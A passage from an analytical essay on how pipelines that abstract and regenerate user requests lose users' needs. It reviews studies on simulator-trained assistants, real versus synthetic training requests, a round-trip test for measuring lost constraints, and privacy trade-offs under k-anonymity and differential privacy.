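The role-play-trained assistant did almost as well as the other when tested with the simulator used in its training. It fell about ten points behind with simulators that behaved more like people, though it stayed well ahead of the untrained assistant. It had no measurable advantage with actual people. A developer who tested it only with the training simulator would have thought the training had worked very well.

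The assistant had learned something that suited its simulated user better than real ones, which supports the argument. But much of what it learned did not carry over to real users, so the premise that habits persist with real requests is doubtful, and a bad habit that appears only with role-playing simulators would not harm real users.

Evidence is mixed on how well training on stated constraints carries over to new ones. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) reports that most models overfit to a small set of constraints that a program can check, such as a word limit, and have difficulty with new ones. But in *VerIF* (2025), a model trained on five types of constraint (length, keywords, format, content and style) also improved on types it had not practised, though less than on those it had. Both papers study requirements stated in the prompt, and neither tested whether a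 model that stops looking for cues during training also stops looking for them afterwards.

#### What the experiment leaves out

Suh and colleagues did not test what happens when judges receive only a category. Their judges received the user's goal and the conversation in every condition. The goal was a model-written summary that probably omitted part of the original need, but every condition used the same kind of summary. Suh and colleagues varied the requests and Gunjal and colleagues came closer to varying the grading, but neither team varied both.

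The assistants were also very small by current standards, and a larger one might depend less on its training partner. The simulators produced whole conversations, but the pipelines described earlier mostly regenerate single requests, so the results for later messages may not apply to those pipelines. The participants had picked topics from a list and did not have to send or publish what they wrote, so they could say which draft they liked but not whether it achieved its purpose, such as a personal statement winning a place on a course.

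A follow-up from Google, *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026), found the same ordering with much smaller differences. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant with simulators built on a 4-billion-parameter model. They also developed simulators that write a private assessment of the assistant's last answer, with a rating from 1 to 5, before replying. The rating can replace the external judge as the reward.

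| Simulator | Source of reward | WildBench checklist items met |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | None | 28.8% |
| Role-playing | External judge | 39.8% |
| Role-playing | Simulator's own rating | 40.5% |
| Fine-tuned on real users | External judge | 40.6% |
| Fine-tuned, with private assessments | External judge | 41.1% |
| Fine-tuned, with private assessments | Simulator's own rating | 41.4% |

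In the follow-up, the role-playing simulator provided most of the benefit, and fine-tuning on real users added less than one point when an external judge set the reward. In the equivalent comparison by Suh and colleagues, with an assistant of the same size, the difference was about five points (37.8% against 42.9%). The two teams used different simulators, judges and ways of assigning the reward, and their papers don't show which of these explains the gap. The follow-up weakens any general claim that training with a role-playing model is useless, but it doesn't measure how much is lost by regenerating the opening message, because every conversation began with a real user's message.

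### Training on real and synthetic requests

Training on regenerated requests produced modest benchmark gains in CodecLM, and in some newer results models trained on synthetic requests beat those trained on real ones. One might expect poor scores instead if this training taught models the wrong thing.

Yu and colleagues started from about 4,000 WildChat requests that had passed a quality filter. A language model sorted them into eight categories, such as "Writing & Storytelling". To produce each new request, the generator received two real ones from the same category, listed what they had in common, made a plan and wrote the request. A separate reward model ranked answers to the new requests, and the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, on pairs of better and worse answers. They tested it on the benchmarks AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, with other language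 models as judges.

The model trained on synthetic requests averaged higher than the one trained on real requests, with or without filters. With filters, the averages were 54.7% for synthetic requests and 50.7% for real ones, up from 27.1% before this training. Without filters, they were 53.9% for synthetic and 46.8% for real. The unfiltered comparison may be fairer, because the researchers filtered synthetic requests more strictly, keeping one in 32 compared with about one in five real ones.

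Ma, Mizuki and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models*. They had a strong model answer the first messages from about 450,000 real chatbot conversations, then fine-tuned smaller models on the resulting pairs. They compared these real requests with synthetic ones from Magpie, a method that gives a model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue with a request. Two of the comparisons used the same number of examples for both sets of requests and the same model to write the answers. In these, the models trained on real requests scored 0.59 and 0.68 points higher on a benchmark of 80 conversations, which a judge scored from 1 to 10.

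The table shows the two studies alongside Suh and colleagues' comparison of training on real conversations and training with the simplest simulator. Scores can be compared only within a row.

| What the generator received | Measure | Real requests | Synthetic requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request or descriptor (49,052 examples) | Score out of 10 | 6.20 | 5.61 |
| No request or descriptor (200,000 examples) | Score out of 10 | 6.50 | 5.82 |
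| Summary of the user's goal | Checklist items met | 61.0% | 53.6% |
| Two complete real requests (filtered) | Average on two benchmarks | 50.7% | 54.7% |

Models trained on synthetic requests outperformed those trained on real ones only when the generator could read complete real requests. This would be expected if the detail in real requests matters, but the studies differ in too many other ways to prove it. Yu and colleagues also tried a simpler method that gave the generator two real requests without asking it to plan. With the filter, the resulting model scored 49.1%, slightly below the one trained on real requests. Both methods gave the generator the same material, so the planning step accounts for the synthetic requests' advantage over real ones.

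There are also reasons for caution about Ma and colleagues' result. They picked the 49,052 or 200,000 real examples with the best answers from a pool of about 450,000, and this selection may have contributed to the result. One base model, OLMo-2, scored higher overall when trained on Magpie (6.85 against 6.49), although it scored higher on the opening turn when trained on the real requests. Ma and colleagues note that the Magpie set in that comparison contained multi-turn conversations, while theirs had only single exchanges.

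The quality of the answers mattered far more than the origin of the requests. When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a model on real requests with their original chatbot answers from 2023, it scored 4.15 at best. With new answers from a stronger model, it scored 6.82. A developer who switched to synthetic requests and better answers at the same time would therefore see a large improvement, which could easily hide a loss of cues in the requests.

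*FineInstructions* (2026) comes closest to abstraction on a large scale. The method turns real users' queries into about 18 million templates, then fills them with material from human-written documents. Models trained from scratch on the result gave better free-form answers on standard benchmarks than models trained on the documents in the usual way. So abstracting requests is compatible with a large gain in general ability. But the paper compared this training with training on ordinary documents and other synthetic data, not on the users' original queries, so it doesn't measure what the templates lost.

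These benchmark results show that synthetic requests don't make a model worse at everything. They are weaker evidence about needs because, as with CodecLM, the judges had no information about the senders beyond the test prompts. A similar lack of information may even give synthetic requests an advantage in training. Yu and colleagues think real requests benefited more from filtering because they are noisier. Some of that noise could be requests like "Timetable?", where a reward model without information about the student can't reliably rank two answers. A generator that writes complete, self-explanatory requests avoids this problem, but filtering out the real requests that the reward model can't rank reliably would remove requests from some of the people whose needs are hardest to guess.

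## How the loss can be measured and reduced

To measure how much of its users' needs a pipeline loses, a developer can run real requests through it and compare the constraints that go in with those that come out. None of the studies in the previous sections ran this round-trip test in full, although it requires little more than some real conversations, the pipeline and people to read the results.

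### A round-trip test

The test has four steps:

1. Annotators read whole conversations and list the constraints on a good response to each opening request. They treat later corrections as evidence of what the opening left out. If the tenant complains that the first draft is too friendly, they add a firm tone to the list.
2. The pipeline reduces each opening request to a task descriptor, and the generator writes a new request from it.
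3. A second group of annotators, who have not seen the originals, lists the constraints in the regenerated requests.
4. For each pair of requests, someone counts the constraints that appear on both lists.

In a hypothetical example, 150 real requests contain 900 constraints, the regenerated requests contain 800, and 240 match. Recall, the share of the original constraints that survive, is 240/900 = 26.7%, so the pipeline lost 660 constraints. Precision, the share of constraints in the regenerated requests that match an original one, is 240/800 = 30%, so the pipeline added 560 constraints that were not in the real requests.

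These figures need a baseline, because some constraints match by chance. For example, nearly everyone who wants an email edited wants its facts kept straight. The developer can also compare each original with a request regenerated from a different user's message of the same kind. If 200 constraints still match, only 40 of the 240 depended on anything specific to the user. It also helps to have both groups annotate some of the same requests. If their lists agree on only 70% of the constraints, even a pipeline that copied every request word for word would score about 70%.

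The overall score also combines constraints that are usually preserved with constraints that are almost always lost. The next table breaks down the same invented totals by kind of constraint.

| Kind of constraint | Original | Regenerated | Matching | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format and length | 200 | 350 | 150 | 75.0% | 42.9% |
| Content | 300 | 300 | 70 | 23.3% | 23.3% |
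| Purpose and audience | 250 | 120 | 18 | 7.2% | 15.0% |
| Earlier attempts and things to avoid | 150 | 30 | 2 | 1.3% | 6.7% |
| All | 900 | 800 | 240 | 26.7% | 30.0% |

If the developer added a descriptor field for format and it preserved 40 more of those constraints, overall recall would rise to 31.1%. This wouldn't help the tenant, because the descriptor would still omit the two unanswered emails.

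A developer who only wants the new requests to resemble real ones as a group, without matching individual users, can use the same table. It shows that this pipeline underrepresents two kinds of constraint. Purpose and audience make up 28% of the original constraints but 15% of the regenerated ones, while earlier attempts and things to avoid fall from 17% to 4%.

Constraints that came up only in later messages and had no cue in the first should also be counted separately, because abstraction did not cause their loss.

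### What annotators miss

Later corrections reveal only the constraints that a user noticed and bothered to mention. Annotators also have to infer tacit constraints from indirect signs, which people seem to find harder than judging other features of a conversation.

In *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation* (Shen, Singhal and Breaux, 2025), a human analyst and GPT-4o checked 30 interview exchanges for 14 common interviewer mistakes and agreed on 81% of the judgements. Agreement was lowest on whether the interviewer had let an unclear statement pass (60%) or failed to draw out a tacit assumption (67%) or tacit knowledge (70%). Agreement between one analyst and one old model is weaker evidence than agreement between two trained annotators, but the pattern suggests that a round-trip test will be least reliable for unclear or tacit constraints, which are the ones it is most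 important to detect.

The overlap between annotators gives a rough idea of how much they all missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next. If two annotators find a and b constraints, with m in common, the estimated total is ab/m. The two reviewers who listened to recordings of student interviews found 27 and 18 ambiguities that the student analysts had missed, and 7 of these were on both lists. The formula gives a total of about 69, and the reviewers found 38 between them. The formula assumes that every ambiguity is equally easy to notice, so the true number is probably higher.

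Adding annotators won't reveal constraints that left no sign in the conversation. To look for those, the developer could ask some users a week later whether the email worked.

### Five remedies

Developers can try to keep more of the user's need at several points in the pipeline or recover it once the assistant is in use.

| Remedy | What it can preserve | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptor fields for purpose, audience and things to avoid | What the user stated or clearly implied under those headings | Descriptors identify people more easily, and a model may fill the fields with guesses |
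| Rewriting a private original | The way one person's circumstances fit together | Weaker privacy, and facts that change in the rewriting |
| A generator fine-tuned on real users | How users write, and which cues usually go with which needs | Access to many private messages, which the generator may memorise |
| Grading against a checklist from the original conversation | Constraints that came out later, as well as those in the opening request | Annotators' time, and unfair criteria if the new request lacks the cues |
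| Training models to ask | Nothing from the original, but the next user can supply what is missing | Users' time, and the need for someone to answer during training |

Adding fields is the easiest change, but the fields have to capture the right information. *URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), a Google system for summarising chatbot use, has a model fill in an "Intent" field for each conversation. In the prompt's example, a user who gets nervous in job interviews asks how to answer behavioural questions and stay calm, and the sample intent is "Seeking advice". The tenant could get the same label. A field for what the user will do with the response and who else will read it would be harder to fill with a stock phrase.

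The fields also need to allow blanks, since a model that must name an audience will invent one if the request doesn't indicate one. When the model infers something, it should record the cue beside the conclusion so that a later reader can disagree, as in "probably wants a gentle tone, because the lease is up for renewal".

Fine-tuning a generator on real users' messages can teach it patterns across a group, such as that people who mention unanswered emails tend to write curtly, but it can't restore a detail lost from one request, such as the tenant's boiler. Suh and colleagues found that people preferred an assistant trained with such a simulator to the untrained one. However, the developer needs permission to train on real messages and has to stop the generator from repeating them.

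Checklists put the user's need into the grading criteria. An annotator who has read the tenant's whole conversation could write "mentions the two unanswered emails" and "doesn't sound apologetic", and the grader would then reward more than brevity. This works only when the new request keeps the cues that the checklist relies on. If the training request is the one about an announcement to a team, no response could sensibly mention two emails to a landlord, so good answers would lose points or wild guesses would gain them. When the opening request has no cue for a constraint, it is fairer to grade whether the response asks about it or offers alternatives.

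### Rewriting a private original

In *Private Seeds, Public LLMs*, Ma and Rajtmajer (2026) start each synthetic text from one private text instead of a category. They tested the method on medical abstracts and on posts from Reddit forums about poverty and money trouble.

A program first masks anything in a post that looks like personal data. A small model then writes several summaries, and the method keeps five that are close to the post in meaning and mood. It adds random noise to their similarity scores and picks the summary with the highest noisy score. A larger model turns this summary into a full post, then rephrases it. Filters remove the synthetic posts that are closest to the private ones and those that a model trained on the synthetic text predicts unusually well.

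This method still abstracts the text and then regenerates it, but the descriptor is a paragraph about one person. Ma and Rajtmajer print one private post beside the output of several methods, which amounts to a round-trip test on a single example. The writer is 25 and has been homeless for a month with a twin sister and the sister's autistic daughter. The table compares how three of the methods handle five details from the post. The general prompt was only to write a passage in the voice of someone struggling with poverty, and its column describes the output most similar to the post.

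| Detail in the post | General prompt | Rewrite from a private summary | Close rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two adult twins and a child with autism | Missing | Autism kept, but the twins are now children | Two siblings and a niece with "special needs" |
| One month behind on the rent | Missing | Kept, without the amount | Kept, with the amount rounded |
| Shelters don't call back or have no room | Missing | Missing | Kept |
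| No family who will help | Missing | Roughly kept ("no one to turn to") | Kept |
| Asks how others got out of this | Missing | Missing | Kept |

The general prompt produced a lone narrator who sleeps in the cold and eats a discarded sandwich. The rewrite from a summary is much closer to the family's situation, and Ma and Rajtmajer present it as a good match in meaning and sentiment. But it omits two essential parts of the request for help, the family's question and the fact that they had already called shelters. An assistant that read it would probably suggest that they call shelters.

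The close rewrite, by an earlier method called RUPTA, keeps all of this but protects the writer less. The researchers ran three standard attacks to test whether a given text was among the private originals. A score of 50 is no better than guessing, and a score far from 50 in either direction indicates a signal. The attacks scored 54, 51 and 50 against Ma and Rajtmajer's method, compared with 78, 29 and 64 against RUPTA.

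Rewriting private posts did not always produce more useful data than using a general prompt. With GPT-4o-mini as the generator and no noise, a small model trained on the rewritten posts predicted the next word of real posts correctly 32.8% of the time, compared with 19.9% for one trained on text from the general prompt. When the researchers added noise for formal privacy, the order reversed. At the mildest of three noise settings, accuracy was 24.6% with the rewritten posts and 32.2% with the general prompt. Next-word accuracy does not measure whether a constraint survived, and nobody trained an assistant on the generated data.

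The formal guarantee also covers only the choice among the five summaries, which a model wrote from the private post. If all five mention an autistic child, choosing among them at random does not hide that detail. Ma and Rajtmajer warn that someone could combine rare details from many synthetic posts to build a profile of a person, even if each post looks safe alone.

Their experiments also show that formal privacy can make a fine-tuned generator's output much less useful. They trained two small models from 2019, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2, directly on the posts. Without formal privacy, the output gave next-word accuracies of 17.9% and 24.4%. With formal privacy, both accuracies fell to about 5% and the text became largely incoherent. Larger generators may do better, and Mireshghallah and colleagues got usable sentences from generators they trained under a formal privacy guarantee.

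### Training models to ask

An assistant can ask the tenant whether they hope to renew the lease instead of guessing. Shen and colleagues tested whether a language model can write the kind of questions a good interviewer asks.

Four graduate students with at least two years in the software industry conducted 14 interviews on how people choose an apartment, a restaurant, a hiking trail or a clinic. The researchers picked 20 of the interviewers' follow-up questions and had GPT-4o write its own follow-up from the conversation that led up to each one. One group of 64 people rated the interviewers' questions from 1 to 6, and another group of 64 rated GPT-4o's.

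A later experiment used 128 cases in which the model and an analyst had both identified the same mistake by the interviewer, such as failing to draw out a tacit assumption. For each case, the model and the analyst each wrote a replacement question meant to avoid that mistake. Another 32 people compared the two questions without knowing who had written them, and rated each from 1 to 5.

| Quality | Interviewer, no guidance (1–6) | GPT-4o, no guidance (1–6) | Analyst, told the mistake (1–5) | GPT-4o, told the mistake (1–5) |
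|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 4.8 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| Clarity | 4.9 | 5.1 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| Likely to get an informative answer | 4.6 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 4.1 |

The differences without guidance were not statistically significant. With guidance, GPT-4o did better on all three qualities, and the raters thought its question avoided the mistake better in 87 of the 128 pairs (68%). So even a model that is now long out of date could write good questions when told what to look for. It did less well when asked to avoid all 14 mistakes at once. By its own marking, only 1 of 30 questions avoided them all, and most failed to explore alternatives.

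Nobody asked the interviewees the new questions, so the study measured how online raters judged the questions, not what the answers would have revealed. The analyst had not taken part in the interviews, and a skilled interviewer might have written better questions. The researchers prompted GPT-4o without training it, so the result suggests that training a model to ask questions is feasible but doesn't test it.

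Singhal, Carvalho and Breaux (2026) tested the assistance in live interviews in a follow-up study, *AI-assisted Script Management for Requirements Elicitation Interviews*. They compared 21 untrained interviewers, who used a model to write their script, track topics and suggest questions, with 22 trained interviewers who worked alone. The assisted interviewers asked more follow-up questions per topic (3.43 against 1.15) but covered fewer topics (9.6 against 14.5). Because the groups differed in training as well as assistance, the comparison doesn't show which caused the difference. The model also built its scripts around seven or eight topics, which may explain some of the narrower coverage.

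A chat user may want an email in ten seconds, so asking more questions is not always better. Whether to ask depends on how much users differ in what they want. If nearly everyone who sends a certain kind of request wants the same thing, a question wastes their time, but it may be worth asking when users are split and the message doesn't indicate which result they want.

A model that learns to ask clarifying questions through reinforcement learning needs a real or simulated user to answer them. A simulator given only "editing: shorten an email" would lack details such as the user's need to renew a lease, so it would make up answers, and the assistant would learn which questions suit an invented user. A simulator could instead hold the annotators' list of constraints from a real conversation and reveal each one only when the assistant asks about it, but this would bring private details back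 into the training process.

### Privacy and useful detail

The details that reveal a need often identify a person. The Reddit post names nobody, but very few households in Los Angeles County can consist of 25-year-old twins and an autistic child who lost a home that rented for $2,200. Some of the same facts determine which shelters could take them. The tenant's landlord would recognise them from a broken boiler, two emails and a lease renewal. Facts like these, which identify someone only in combination, are called quasi-identifiers.

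One way to limit the risk is k-anonymity, which requires each person's quasi-identifiers to match those of at least k − 1 other people in the set of records. With k = 20, a developer could release "email to a landlord about a repair" if at least 20 people shared that description. If only six people still matched after the lease renewal was added, the developer would have to leave the renewal out.

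Each extra field makes this harder. A descriptor with seven fields and four possible values in each has 4⁷ = 16,384 combinations. If 10,000 tenants were spread evenly across them, more than half would share their combination with no other tenant. Even a large group isn't always safe, since anyone who knows a tenant belongs to it learns whatever all its members have in common.

Differential privacy limits the process that produces a release, whatever the release looks like. Let M be a process that includes some randomness, and let x and x′ be two datasets that differ by one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every possible set of outputs E,

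Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ.

Adding or removing the tenant's conversation can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. With ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.1, so an observer learns very little about whether the conversation was included. With ε = 5 the factor is about 148.

Urania applies this guarantee to summaries of chatbot conversations. It groups similar conversations with a differentially private clustering method, adds noise to the size of each group and skips groups whose noisy size is too small. For each sampled conversation, a model chooses up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. Urania then counts the keywords in each group, adds noise to the counts and keeps the keywords with the highest noisy counts. Another model writes a summary from these keywords alone.

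Clio's protection is heuristic, meaning it usually works but has no proof, and it depends on how well Claude follows instructions to leave out private details. Knop and Liu (2025) point out in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* that Urania's guarantee holds even if a model fails to redact something, because noise limits what any one conversation can contribute. Razeghi (2026) notes in *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* that researchers have since found heuristic protection inadequate.

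Urania's provable privacy guarantee makes its summaries less detailed. Liu and colleagues ran Urania and a simplified copy of Clio on the same public conversations and measured how many of the copy's topics also appeared in Urania's summaries.

| Privacy setting | ε for clustering | ε for keyword counts | Topics covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No formal privacy | No limit | No limit | 90.7% |
| Very low | 10 | 5 | 72.3% |
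| Low | 8 | 4 | 46.1% |
| Medium | 4 | 2 | 27.1% |
| High | 2 | 1 | 7.8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the "very low" privacy setting to 300 at the "high" one, so the summaries lost over 90% of the topics. Yet even "high" is not very strict. The system uses another 1 of ε for cluster sizes and 1 for building the keyword list, so the total ε is 5, which allows the factor of 148. That factor is a worst case, and the real risk to most users is probably much smaller. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the drop to the clustering method, so a better one might lose less.

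When language models acting as judges were shown a conversation and both summaries, they preferred Urania's to the Clio copy's 62% to 70% of the time, despite the lost detail. In one example, a user asks whether the assistant speaks Russian. The copy of Clio files this under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania files it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Liu and colleagues suspect that human judges would have been more sensitive to such losses. A round-trip test might likewise give too high a score if a model does all the matching.

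Urania's guarantee also covers each conversation separately, so a tenant who mentions the boiler in ten chats has weaker protection than one who mentions it once. Razeghi's system caps how much each user can contribute in total, but it reports only on concepts listed before anyone looked at the data. It could count disputes over repairs if they were on the list, but would miss a need nobody had thought of.

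A generator could write new requests from Urania's summaries without weakening the privacy guarantee, because anything derived only from a differentially private result has the same guarantee. But the protection that keeps the tenant's lease private also prevents the generator from taking the lease into account.

The conflict is milder for a developer who wants to match users only as a group. In the earlier example of 100 tenants, a developer could publish how many needed a gentle email and how many needed a firm one, counting tenants who mentioned the lease separately from those who didn't. With ε = 1, the noise would typically change each of these four counts by about one person. A generator that followed the noisy counts would keep most of the link between mentioning the lease and the kind of email needed. But if only two tenants in the data were facing eviction, the noise could easily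 hide them. To preserve such rare needs, the developer would have to ask those tenants for permission to use what they wrote.
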